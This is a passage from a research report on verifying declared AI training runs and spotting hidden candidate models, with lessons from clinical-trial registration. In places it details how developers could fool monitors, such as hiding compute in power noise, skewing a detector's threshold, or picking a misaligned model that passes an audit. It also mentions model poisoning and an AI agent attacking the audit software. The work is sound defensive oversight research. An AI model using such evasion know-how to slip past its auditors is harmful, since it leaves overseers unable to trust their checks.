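If the trainer and the auditor could get identical weights, they could compare hashes and would need no tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this for three types of NVIDIA GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most of the discrepancies between GPUs. A few remain because a value can fall almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one GPU may round it up while another rounds it down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds the same way if its own result is also near the halfway point.

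With this log, the auditor reproduced the training of a 23-million-parameter image model and a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, down to the last bit. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The main drawback is the size of the log, which takes up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, or 400 gigabytes over 20,000 steps, although the auditor needed only around 20 of the logged decisions at each step. The method also doesn't yet cover training spread across many GPUs, which every frontier developer uses.

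Exact matches make *optimistic verification* possible, in which people accept a result by default and investigate only if someone disputes it. Suppose an auditor doubts a run with 1,024 checkpoints. The auditor repeats the training, builds a Merkle tree from the checkpoints, and compares its root with the developer's. If the roots differ, the two sides compare the halves of their trees, then the quarters, and after ten rounds they find the first checkpoint that differs. A judge then re-runs only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint to see who is right.

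The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, which takes much more computation than checking a sample. But this method can find a single false step anywhere in the run. It also gives the auditor evidence that a third party can check with little computation, which would be useful if a developer denied the auditor's finding. Srivastava and colleagues note that one honest auditor is enough, whereas *OVIG* needs an honest majority.

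### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* avoids most of the rounding problem by replaying updates on the machine doing the training. Its software runs alongside the training program and writes a record of every update to the weights. Each record contains short summaries of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update, along with hashes of the data. It also contains the hash of the previous record and a digital signature made with a single-use key, so nobody can later remove or alter a record without breaking the chain of hashes.

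After the software has fixed the contents of a record, it uses a pseudorandom number computed from them to determine whether to replay that update. In the tests, it replayed 1% of updates. An outside verifier then checks the chain of records and the replay results, from the declared initial state to the released checkpoint, without repeating any training.

Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the software first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes only the smaller result, which the paper calls a sketch. Suppose the sketch reduces each row of 4,000 weights to 40 numbers. The researchers prove that any change to a row that leaves those 40 numbers the same must alter at least 41 of its weights, so an attacker can't secretly adjust just a few.

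That guarantee is modest for a model with billions of weights, so the researchers also tried to train a finished model to change its answers on chosen texts while keeping its sketch the same. Every altered model they report failed the check.

If the software replays a random 1% of updates and a replay exposes any false one, the chance of catching at least one of m false updates is 1 − 0.99^m. This is 87% for 200 false updates and 18% for 20, regardless of the length of the run. But a developer that passed off all its extra training as a single update would be caught only 1% of the time. If the software also logged how far the weights moved at each update, the unusually large movement should stand out.

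The researchers tested models with between 100 million and two billion parameters. For the largest, on two GPUs, the software made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. They chose a favourable setting, because the software can do much of its work while the GPUs exchange data. In separate tests on a small model, they added, removed or replaced training text, and detected nearly all changes of the size that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model.

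An auditor could also use the records to check whether the developer had trained on the auditor's test scenarios. The records include hashes of every short passage in the training text, so the auditor can hash its scenarios and search for matches without the developer revealing its data. The search would find only exact wording, because a paraphrase would have different hashes.

All of this depends on the recording software, which runs on a machine that the developer controls. The researchers assume that the developer can't alter the software, forge its output or extract its secrets. They obfuscate the code to protect it, but don't claim that this is completely secure. They had an AI coding agent attack the software for eight hours without success, but did not commission a professional security audit. That may be good enough for academic leaderboards, the use they have in mind. A frontier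 developer has skilled security engineers and a lot to gain from cheating, so an auditor would want stronger protection, such as running the software on hardware that the developer doesn't control.

The guarantee also assumes that the verifier registers each attempt in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could restart a dishonest run until the replays happened to miss every false update. A training-plan registration could list the attempts and state the rule for restarts after hardware failures.

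### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the auditor check the run without trusting any software on the developer's machines, and the developer could keep its data private. The developer commits to its dataset and starting weights, then computes a proof that the declared procedure turns them into the committed final weights. The proof covers every step, so even one false update would make it fail. The auditor still has to confirm that the committed dataset is the one in the registration.

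These proofs are very slow to compute. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with ten million parameters, using a batch of 16 images. At that rate, 20,000 steps would take about ten months. Their own method took six seconds per step on the same task, but it requires an auditor whom the developer trusts with its data. They add that proof systems often have to approximate some of a network's operations, which can make the trained model worse.

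Proofs have become faster since then. *Training Witnesses* cites a 2025 system that takes less than a second to prove each update of a model with ten million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with two billion would need up to 200 seconds per update, or about 46 days for 20,000 updates. Frontier models are far larger and use much more data per update. *Training Witnesses* also mentions a 2026 proposal for proofs at frontier scale that would need dedicated hardware, but describes it as a formal sketch.

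### The gap in reinforcement learning

All these methods assume that the training data exists before the run or can at least be recorded as a fixed input. In reinforcement learning, much of the data consists of the model's own scored attempts at tasks, which it produces during the run. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer can't derive a seed from data that doesn't exist yet.

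A developer could record each attempt and its score, and a verifier could then re-run the updates from these records. This would confirm that the recorded attempts and scores produced the new weights, but not that the model made those attempts or that the declared grader scored them. For example, a developer could write a few hundred answers by hand and record them as the model's.

The verifier would also need to load some of the checkpoints, generate attempts with the recorded random seeds, and run the committed grader on those attempts. Here too, if two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ. Some tasks also involve websites or other programs that won't respond the same way twice, so the developer would have to record those responses as well.

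Until someone tests such a scheme, an auditor can probably verify the supervised part of post-training, in which the model learns from fixed examples, but will have to rely on the developer's logs for the rest. The table compares the methods, though their overheads are not directly comparable because the researchers measured them against different baselines.

| Method | What a pass supports | Who must see the training data | Overhead | Largest model tested | Reinforcement learning |
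|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data (Choi and colleagues) | The model recently saw the declared data at each stage; re-run segments match | The verifier | 1.3% of training compute for the new tests, plus any re-runs | 1 billion parameters for the memorisation effect; 124 million for simulated attacks | Does not apply |
| Exact replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | The whole run followed the declared procedure | The auditor | 1.2–1.4 times the usual time for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor | 117 million | Not tested |
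| *SciCheck* | The sampled segments followed the declared procedure, within a tolerance | The verifier | 1.5–2.3 times the cost of one retraining | 500,000 | Not tested |
| *OVIG* | The sampled stretches followed the declared procedure, within a tolerance | The committee; the design makes the dataset public | 14.3% more computation, with 5% of the run checked | 4 billion, with 25 million being trained in the attack tests | Not tested |
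| *Training Witnesses* | Most of the recorded updates followed the declared procedure, if nobody tampered with the recording software | Nobody outside the developer | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | 2 billion | Not tested |
| Zero-knowledge proof (the 2024 system) | Every step covered by the proof followed the declared procedure | Nobody outside the developer | 22 minutes per step | 10 million | Not tested |

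## Look for runs that were left out

Commitments and training checks cover only what the developer entered in the register. The developer can secretly select among candidates that it never entered, or that it entered and never showed to anyone. An auditor could confirm every hash, date and transcript in the register and still know nothing about these candidates.

### Twenty sealed candidates

Suppose a developer trains twenty candidate models and, before the audit, commits to all of them by hashing each with a random value. It tests the twenty with its own tools, picks the one that looks cleanest, and opens only that commitment. The auditor confirms that the hash matches and that the commitment predates the tests, then reports a clean audit of a properly committed model.

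If the developer put the candidates under one Merkle root, the auditor receives the chosen candidate and at most five hashes. The auditor can't tell from those hashes whether they cover nineteen other candidates or only a system prompt and some settings. If the developer published twenty separate commitments under unrelated labels, the auditor may not realize they belong together.

The remedy is for the developer to number each commitment ("candidate 7 of 20"), publish the total, and sign the complete list before the audit begins. It then opens every entry to the auditor or accounts for it, for example by showing that run 7 stopped at step 3,000 when a machine failed. Only the auditor needs to see the files, so the public record can be as short as twenty numbers with a line about each. An entry that the developer can't or won't open should count as a failed audit, because otherwise deleting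 a file would be the easiest way to hide a bad result.

A developer can get round this rule by training twenty candidates and registering only one, as "candidate 1 of 1". In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) recommends that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs, but concedes that this wouldn't prove they hadn't trained other models too. Clinical trial registers have similar gaps, because some researchers never register their trials and others register them but never report the results. To establish that a register is complete, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the developer enters, such as the activity of the developer's chips, the auditor's own logs and the memories of the developer's staff.

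### Snapshots from the chips

Training uses a lot of computation, so one approach is to compare the work that a developer's chips did with the work that its declared runs explain. This is called *compute accounting*, and a large surplus suggests an undeclared run. Shavit's proposal, which is meant to let governments enforce rules on very large training runs, works like this:

1. An international body tracks AI chips from the factory onwards and keeps a directory of who owns each one.
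2. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights then in its memory. The firmware hashes the copy and stores the hash where the owner can't change it.
3. For each snapshot, the developer supplies a training transcript that explains how those weights arose. It can hand over only hashes at first, to protect its data.
4. A verifier tests the transcripts, for example by re-running random segments.
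5. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips to confirm that the owner still has them, has reported their logs and hasn't tampered with them.

The random timing stops the developer from loading innocent weights just before a snapshot. To check a register with this scheme, an auditor would also match each transcript to a registered run. A snapshot that matched no registered run's transcript would reveal an omitted run.

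A developer could disguise one long run as several short ones by starting each from the final weights of the last, so Shavit suggests that every run should begin from random weights generated from a short seed. A post-training run can't do that because it starts from a trained model. Its transcript would have to begin at a checkpoint already covered by another transcript, and so on back to pretraining.

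Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine. For a developer with 100,000 chips, each saving a snapshot every ten days on average, they would need about 771 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 operations. The number is inversely proportional to the run's size, so a variant using 1% as much compute would require about 77,000 inspections a year. That variant would leave around 115 snapshots across the chips, so complete, accurate logs would easily expose it. Inspections are needed because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security features.

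Shavit leaves small runs and fine-tuning out of scope, partly because people can do them on consumer hardware. This matters less for a register, because a frontier developer would still need data-centre chips to post-train its largest model. A bigger problem is that a developer could train its undeclared variants on exempt chips. Some chips would be exempt because the firmware can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling.

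### What researchers have tested since

The scheme remains a design. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the trustworthy monitoring firmware such methods need does not yet exist. Researchers have therefore looked at measurements from outside the chip, which the developer can't falsify through software.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three ways to do the accounting with such measurements. A verifier can count the hours during which chips were active and subtract the hours the declared work should have taken. It can estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. Or it can check whether power use over time fits the declared work. They consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and warn that developers could probably circumvent the technical methods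 until research advances much further.

Counting hours requires an assumption about efficiency. If the verifier assumes that training runs at 40% of a chip's top speed and the developer reaches 50%, a fifth of the hours are free for hidden work. Developers also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a declared run of 10^25 operations might have involved 1.5 × 10^25 for this reason. If the verifier doesn't check that the extra operations were repeated calculations, they could be hidden work half the size of the declared run.

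Power is also a poor guide to the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured NVIDIA A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varied by a factor of two even within one number format, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. In one demonstration, a cheating run did the declared calculations on numbers that take little energy and spent the savings on hidden work in a cheaper format. It used as much energy as an honest run, yet the hidden work amounted to 41% of the chip's capacity and nearly twice as many operations as the declared work. They calculate that in the worst case the meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because they measure capacity in the slower, declared format.)

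Their limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and make several assumptions about the hidden work. This requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and they say no method for establishing it from outside is ready for use.

Checking the pattern of power use has gone better in tests, though the tests addressed a different problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a clamp-on probe to record the supply current of one NVIDIA H200 while the chip was idle or running a small language model for users. A detector fitted only to this declared work caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a typical delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

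In that experiment, any training was a violation. When a developer has declared four runs and secretly does a fifth, the detector has to accept training as normal. Kimpson shows the likely result by testing an operator who secretly trains while the verifier is recording the declared work. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one form of training. The detector still recognised ordinary training, so a simple check on known examples would not have revealed the problem.

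*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as temperature and memory use, to distinguish training from other work. Its classifier was 98.2% accurate, but 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised cases. It, too, detects only whether a chip is training.

A power meter for a whole data centre seems even less suited to finding variants. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, that a large training run produces. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute observations. The simulated building also contained four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, whether or not the large run was present. The detector treats these smaller runs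 as background, and an undeclared post-training variant would look much like one of them.

Monitoring network traffic doesn't solve the problem either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that nobody can remove the results of undeclared work. But in hidden selection, the developer only needs to remove the declared model and can delete the nineteen rejected candidates inside the data centre.

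### Three variants inside the error

A hypothetical example shows why omitted post-training runs are hard to detect. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of computation and each post-training variant uses 1. The developer declares one variant, for a total of 101 units, and the verifier can measure the total to within 3%. That margin is just over three units, so the developer could train three more variants and the verifier couldn't distinguish the extra computation from measurement error.

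Even this imprecise limit would help a reader. If all the candidates are misaligned and the audit has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, four candidates have a 34% chance of producing at least one clean audit, compared with 88% for twenty. But a 3% error is optimistic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham reach 5.9% under their most favourable assumptions, which would leave room for about six hidden variants if the declared work kept the chips almost fully busy. They also measured only individual chips and have not extended the method to a whole facility.

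Metering post-training separately would work better. If the developer did all its post-training on one cluster and declared ten variants there, a 3% error would equal 0.3 of one variant's compute, so an extra variant would stand out. The verifier would have to make sure that the developer didn't train variants elsewhere. Kimpson's detector is better suited to that, since the other clusters would be serving users and any training on them would be suspicious. Reinforcement learning complicates this, because a chip generating the model's attempts at tasks does much the same work as one answering users.

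A developer can produce some candidates without extra training. If a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the developer has twenty by step 20,000 and can test them all and submit the best. The chips have done only the declared training, so even perfect records of computation would show nothing wrong. Averaging checkpoints to make new models also takes almost no computation. The only protection is a rule, fixed before training, that determines which checkpoint will be the candidate. The auditor can then check that the submitted file comes from the declared step, and the developer gains nothing from having tested the others unless it abandons the run.

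### Counting audits instead of runs

A hidden candidate is harmful because the developer can use its test result to choose among candidates. An auditor could therefore count the tests without monitoring the training.

Suppose the audit tool runs only on a machine that the auditor controls. Each time someone loads a model, the tool adds a sequentially numbered entry with the date, the hash of the weights and the tests performed. The number of different hashes is the number of candidates tested, and a repeated hash means a repeated audit. The log includes averaged models and extra checkpoints, which don't show up in compute accounting. If the developer makes a trivial change to a model and resubmits it, the log counts a new candidate, so this error makes the developer look worse.

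The private variants on Chatbot Arena show that omitted runs can be found when every test takes place on a site that the developers don't control. Singh and colleagues counted Meta's variants from outside, using about 5,800 battles scraped from the site and the models' answers about their own identity. The arena's operator could have produced the number from its own records.

The tool needs to be hard to copy, so that the developer can't run it unlogged. If the weights have to stay in the developer's building, the auditor may need to install a sealed machine there that the developer can't extract the software from. Auditors who work for the same developer also need to pool their logs, or the developer could go from one to another looking for a better result without anyone noticing.

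Even a perfect log fails if the developer has tools similar to the auditor's. The largest developers employ many of the people who invent interpretability methods. An in-house test can be worse than the auditor's as long as the two are correlated.

Suppose a developer has twenty misaligned candidate models, and the auditor's tool would wrongly pass 10% of such models. The developer's own test passes 90% of the models that the auditor would pass and 10% of those that the auditor would fail. A misaligned model that passes the developer's test then has a 50% chance of passing the audit. At least one of the twenty will almost certainly pass the developer's test, so the developer has about a 49% chance of passing the audit at the first attempt. The auditor would log only one model and one audit, and a reader who trusted that log would put the chance at 10%.

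Keeping the auditor's scenarios private weakens the correlation but can't remove it, because two good tests for the same trait should usually agree. The log therefore gives only a minimum number of attempts. Someone has to check the developer's own records to learn about the rest.

### Records and people

A large developer keeps many records for its everyday work. A job scheduler, which assigns chips to tasks, records who started each run, when, and on how many chips. Experiment trackers store each run's settings and results so researchers can compare runs. Storage systems record when someone created, copied or deleted a file, and a terabyte-sized checkpoint is hard to overlook. Evaluation systems keep scores, often with the path of the checkpoint that produced them.

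To find entries missing from a ledger, financial auditors start from the underlying documents and look for each one in the ledger, because checking the ledger's entries against the documents won't reveal an omission. An auditor of a training register should do the same, starting from every job above a certain size and every checkpoint that has a score for the audited trait, and looking for each one in the register. Software can do most of the matching, but people need to examine whatever it can't match, such as a run labelled "test2-final" that used 2,000 chips for four days.

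The records can also reveal selection that uses almost no computation. If the evaluation system has hidden-objective scores for twenty checkpoints of run 3 and the register lists only one, the auditor can ask about the other nineteen. But the developer controls all of these systems and can delete or relabel entries. To make later changes harder to hide, the auditor can ask for read-only access from the start of training, or have the developer send a daily hash of the records to an outside timestamp service. Neither helps if the developer runs a secret project on separate systems.

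People can still remember a training run after its records are deleted. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees. They list who would probably know about an undeclared use of a known cluster: the researchers doing the work, the managers who ordered it, anyone who helped deceive the monitors, and the staff who run the cluster.

They suggest interviews in which employees check what the developer declared about their work. Each employee would read the relevant entries on a supervised computer, with a representative of each side in the room but unable to see the screen. They also propose that relevant staff routinely visit a building secured by the verifier, all for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out. These precautions are meant for agreements between rival states. For a commercial audit, private interviews with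 everyone who can start a large job might be enough.

Baker and colleagues say these methods are the easiest to introduce but that their effect is unclear, because a developer could divide up the work or rely on loyal staff. Hidden selection is also easier to keep quiet than the large violations they discuss, because a handful of people can train a variant and one person can choose among twenty checkpoints. That person may not think they have done anything wrong, since picking the best checkpoint is a normal part of the job. The registration therefore has to say plainly that picking a checkpoint this way without telling the auditor is a violation. Interviewers should also ask specific questions, such as "Which versions of this model did you test for hidden objectives, and which of them are missing from this list?", which is harder to evade than "Is the register complete?"

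### Which measure finds which omission

The table ranks the measures for each kind of omission. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody seems to have tested the measures against each other.

| What the developer left out | Most likely to expose it | Next best | Little or no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committed candidate that it never opened | Numbered entries with a public total | Interviews | Compute accounting |
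| A whole pretraining run | Compute accounting | Job records, interviews and whistleblowers | Audit-tool log, unless the developer tested the model with that tool |
| A post-training variant | Job and storage records | Interviews; compute accounting on a separately metered cluster | A power meter for the whole data centre |
| An extra checkpoint or averaged model, tested with the auditor's tool | Audit-tool log | The developer's evaluation records | Compute accounting |
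| An extra checkpoint or averaged model, tested in-house | The developer's evaluation records | Interviews and whistleblowers | Compute accounting, audit-tool log |

A developer and an auditor starting now could number the entries and set the checkpoint rule with almost no extra work. They could then add the audit-tool log and access to job and evaluation records, which address the omissions that matter most for hidden selection. Compute accounting takes the most work and is the least developed measure. It is most useful against a developer that would falsify all its internal records, though such a developer is also the most likely to defeat it.

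A reader who is unsure how many candidates were tested can work out how many hidden ones it would take to change the conclusion. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) does this for leaderboards. It offers no fixed correction, because the number of hidden variants is unknown. Instead, it calculates how many there could be before a model's lead is no longer convincing, given how closely the variants' scores are correlated. If an audit independently misses one misaligned model in ten, a training programme that produces only misaligned models is more likely than not to get at least one clean result once there are seven candidates. A reader who is confident that the developer tested no more than two or three can therefore still learn something from a clean audit.

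## Learn from the compliance record of clinical trials

Medical researchers have had public registers since 2000, so clinical trials are the best available evidence of how people behave when asked to declare their plans. The record is mixed. Many researchers register late, about a third of trials have a different main outcome in print than in the register, and nearly a third of the trials that US law probably covers have no results in the official database. We can't use these percentages to predict what AI developers would do, but each failure has a close equivalent in AI training.

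### How registration became compulsory

ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine, and the ISRCTN Registry both opened in 2000. Their aims included helping trials recruit participants and reducing selective reporting, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023). A scandal over the antidepressant paroxetine soon showed why reducing selective reporting mattered. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* reports that the drug's maker, SmithKline Beecham (now GlaxoSmithKline), concealed results showing that it did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts.

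In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication. Researchers had to register a trial by the time they enrolled the first patient, and thousands of journals now claim to follow this rule. But editors can refuse only the papers they receive, so the rule has no effect on a company that would rather not publish.

A 2007 US law filled part of that gap. The law and a 2016 rule that clarified and expanded it require researchers to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and to post summary results within a year of collecting the last participant's data on the main outcome. The requirements apply to certain trials of drugs, biological products and devices, but not to the earliest (phase 1) drug trials. The Good Men Project cites an estimate that the requirements cover slightly less than a quarter of all trials.

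### Registering after the fact

A researcher who registers a trial after seeing its data can describe whatever plan fits the results, and a developer who registers a training plan after the run has finished could do the same.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect*, compared a random sample of trial reports published between 2011 and 2015 with the trial registries. Researchers had registered 92 of the 559 trials (16.5%) only after completing them. Another 74 (13.2%) had registry entries that did not clearly describe the primary outcome, the main measure by which a trial is judged. Only four trials were unregistered, but the search looked for reports containing registry-related words, so it probably missed many unregistered trials.

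*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) examined 486 trials published in ten leading American specialty journals that all endorsed registration. The team could find no registration for 47 trials (10%), even after writing to the researchers. Of the other 439, researchers had registered 99 (23%) more than 30 days after enrolment began.

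For 67 of those 99 trials, the first participants' results could have been available before the trial was registered. Gopal and colleagues give the example of a trial that starts enrolling in February, measures its outcome after six weeks, and is registered in November. They can't tell whether anybody looked at the early data. But the register normally lists both the enrollment start date and the registration date, so an editor could have spotted the problem in a few minutes, and the journals published the trials anyway. An auditor who receives a training-plan registration should therefore first compare its date with the start of the first run.

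On-time registration seems to improve slowly. Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025), in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, studied 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them on time. The share rose from 52% for trials with a 2014 completion date to 71% later in the period, about a decade after the editors' rule.

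All three samples started from publications or from the register itself. An unregistered, unpublished trial would appear in none of them, so these figures are not enough to calculate how complete the registers are.

### Changing the main outcome

A trial usually measures many things, so researchers can make a disappointing treatment look better by choosing a new primary outcome on which it happened to do well. This is called *outcome switching*. In one case quoted in the 2023 review, the registered primary outcome was how well participants could see after six months, but the published one was how many developed short-sightedness after three years. A developer that submitted a checkpoint from a different step than the registered one would be doing much the same.

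The choice of outcome measure can greatly change a trial's result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of a bleeding outcome. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, ranged from 0.23 (a large and highly significant effect) to 0.94 (almost no effect). The original researchers therefore had plenty of room to choose selectively, though the reanalysis does not show that they did.

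The 2023 review included 89 articles on how often registered and published outcomes differ, 70 of which compared primary outcomes across a total of 6,314 studies. Its pooled estimates were that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% had at least one in a secondary outcome. Results varied widely between articles, and the reviewers would expect a new article of this kind to find a rate for primary outcomes anywhere between 10% and 68%.

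These figures include honest changes. The reviewers wanted to count undisclosed discrepancies in trials registered in advance, but 57 of the 89 articles did not report how many studies had disclosed their changes. Many also didn't state when the trials were registered, or which version of the registry entry was compared with the paper. The reviewers therefore couldn't separate sensible changes that researchers had explained from those they had concealed. If a training register included dated amendments and a full list of deviations, readers could exclude the disclosed changes from their count.

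Other evidence suggests that the changes tend to favour statistically significant results. In a 2009 study that Prieto and colleagues cite, 19 of the 23 discrepancies that could be assessed did so, and in another study 54 of 82 did. Prieto and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, so they may have left out less striking results.

Chen and colleagues found that 130 of the 389 trials with a clear and timely registration (33.4%) had changed a primary outcome. In about half of those, the registered outcome was missing from the paper or no longer labelled as primary. Among the 338 trials for which they could calculate an effect, those with a changed outcome had odds ratios that were on average 16% lower, meaning more favourable to the treatment. If a typical trial with unchanged outcomes had an odds ratio of 0.50, one with a changed outcome would have 0.42.

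That difference grew slightly when the researchers adjusted for other features of the trials. But when they left out trials with more than two treatment groups, it shrank to 4%, which could easily be chance. They had no information about why anyone had changed an outcome. Switching probably exaggerates published effects somewhat, but 16% is too uncertain to use as a correction, and we have no reason to expect the same number for audits.

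Vague registry entries make the true discrepancy rate hard to know, because a published outcome can't contradict a registered one that specifies almost nothing. When the register listed "anxiety level" and the paper reported a score on a particular anxiety scale, Gopal and colleagues counted the two as consistent because they had no proof of a change. They had to exclude entries such as "efficacy of intervention".

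Miron, Gonçalves and Musen (2020), in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*, analysed 302,091 records and found that automatic checks had worked well for dates, numbers and menu choices, but that outcome measures and study design were often missing or underspecified. The entry form also treated omissions inconsistently, giving a warning for some missing required items and only a note for others. A form for training plans could easily reject an entry that omits the number of runs, but a person would still have to read the selection rule and decide whether it excludes anything.

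### Results that never appear

Failing to post results most closely resembles hidden selection, because a reader who sees nine favourable trials may not know about the tenth. Estimates of how often this happens depend on whether they count late results as missing.

In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, reported from an internal analysis that 29.6% of the studies that were past their deadline and very likely covered by the law had submitted no results to ClinicalTrials.gov. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't disclose which years it had examined or how many studies were of drugs and how many of devices.

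The Good Men Project cites another analysis in which as many as 59% of covered trials missed the deadline. The two figures are compatible, because a trial that posts its results two years late has missed the deadline but now has results posted.

Outside researchers do much of the counting. Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* is a public tracker that follows individual trials and ranks their sponsors, the organisations responsible for them. The institute, part of the University of Oxford, built it because the FDA does not track compliance publicly. Malički and colleagues quote its count for April 2025, when 78% of 25,691 trials had reported. (They describe these as reports within a year, but the tracker has a category for late reports, so the count may include them.)

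Researchers had made some form of results available for 58% of the 1,091 California trials within two years and for 81% within five. The law required results from only 92 of the trials, and only two of those were both overdue and mainly the responsibility of a California university. The groups aren't strictly comparable, since other institutions were responsible for some of the 92. But Malički and colleagues note that many universities monitor the trials that the law covers and few monitor the rest, which may explain much of the difference in reporting.

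A European Union register created in 2022 has had similar trouble. Pharmvestnik's *В Европе результаты половины КИ публикуют с нарушением правил раскрытия информации*, a Russian trade article relaying a STAT News report, describes the register's first review. Results had appeared on time for 49.6% of trials, and complete results for 42%. Some sponsors had uploaded blank or technical documents, or a trial protocol with no findings, apparently so that the system would not mark them as late. An AI developer could likewise fill an audit field with a file with no findings, so whoever runs the register has to check what the files contain.

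Missing results are sometimes oversights rather than concealed failures. Till Bruckner, a researcher at the Karolinska Institute, told The Good Men Project that listed companies have a reason to hide unfavourable findings, but that reporting can also be overlooked. A developer may likewise forget the entry for a run it abandoned when its engineers moved to another project. Someone reading a clean audit can't tell whether a missing result was forgotten or hidden, so the rule that an unexplained entry counts as a failed audit should apply in both cases.

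### Eight notices and no fines

The FDA normally begins with a preliminary notice that encourages the sponsor to comply. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can seek a fine. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, puts the maximum at $10,000 a day. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe more than $3.6 million.

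The agency has barely used these powers. By July 2026, the table in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed no fines and eight formal notices, the earliest dated April 2021.

UAEM petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to start imposing fines. The FDA (2024) declined to commit to either and explained why in a letter. To fine a sponsor, it has to assemble evidence and witnesses and prove the violation. The sponsor can demand a hearing before an administrative judge, appeal to a government board, and then go to a federal court. The FDA would rather spend its limited staff time where it expects the greatest benefit to public health, and it considered its existing approach effective.

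Deciding whether the law covers a trial is slow. According to the letter, no algorithm can do this reliably, so staff have to read non-public documents for each trial. Malički and colleagues had the same difficulty because the register has no field showing which trials the law covers. Designers of a training register can avoid this problem by defining coverage with easily established facts, such as whether anyone has scored a model for the audited trait, and by requiring the developer to record the answer when it files.

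Formal notices seem to work on the sponsors that receive them. The sponsors that received the first five had all resolved their cases by December 2023. In the 2026 table, six of the eight notices have a response letter, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice. UAEM, which is very critical of the agency, agrees that notices usually bring compliance. But the agency has sent so few that a sponsor that posted no results could reasonably expect not to hear from it.

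On March 30, 2026, the FDA wrote to far more people, messaging over 2,200 companies and researchers connected with more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not completed the register's quality checks. Gottfried (2026) explains in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial Results* that the messages asked for voluntary compliance before the agency considered going further, and were not formal notices.

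Nicholas DeVito, who studies research integrity at the Bennett Institute, welcomed the messages. He told The Good Men Project that notifying people about their missing results might be enough to get more of them posted, without lawsuits or public notices. This is plausible if many of the missing results are oversights. In October the FDA sent letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). The letters show that the FDA was still pursuing individual cases, but not how many of the 2,200 recipients of the messages had posted their results by then. Without that count, we can't tell whether a reminder on this scale works.

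### Whether registering makes results more honest

Registration has clearly made misbehaviour easier to detect, because without a register nobody could have counted the discrepancies. It is harder to show that registration makes researchers behave better.

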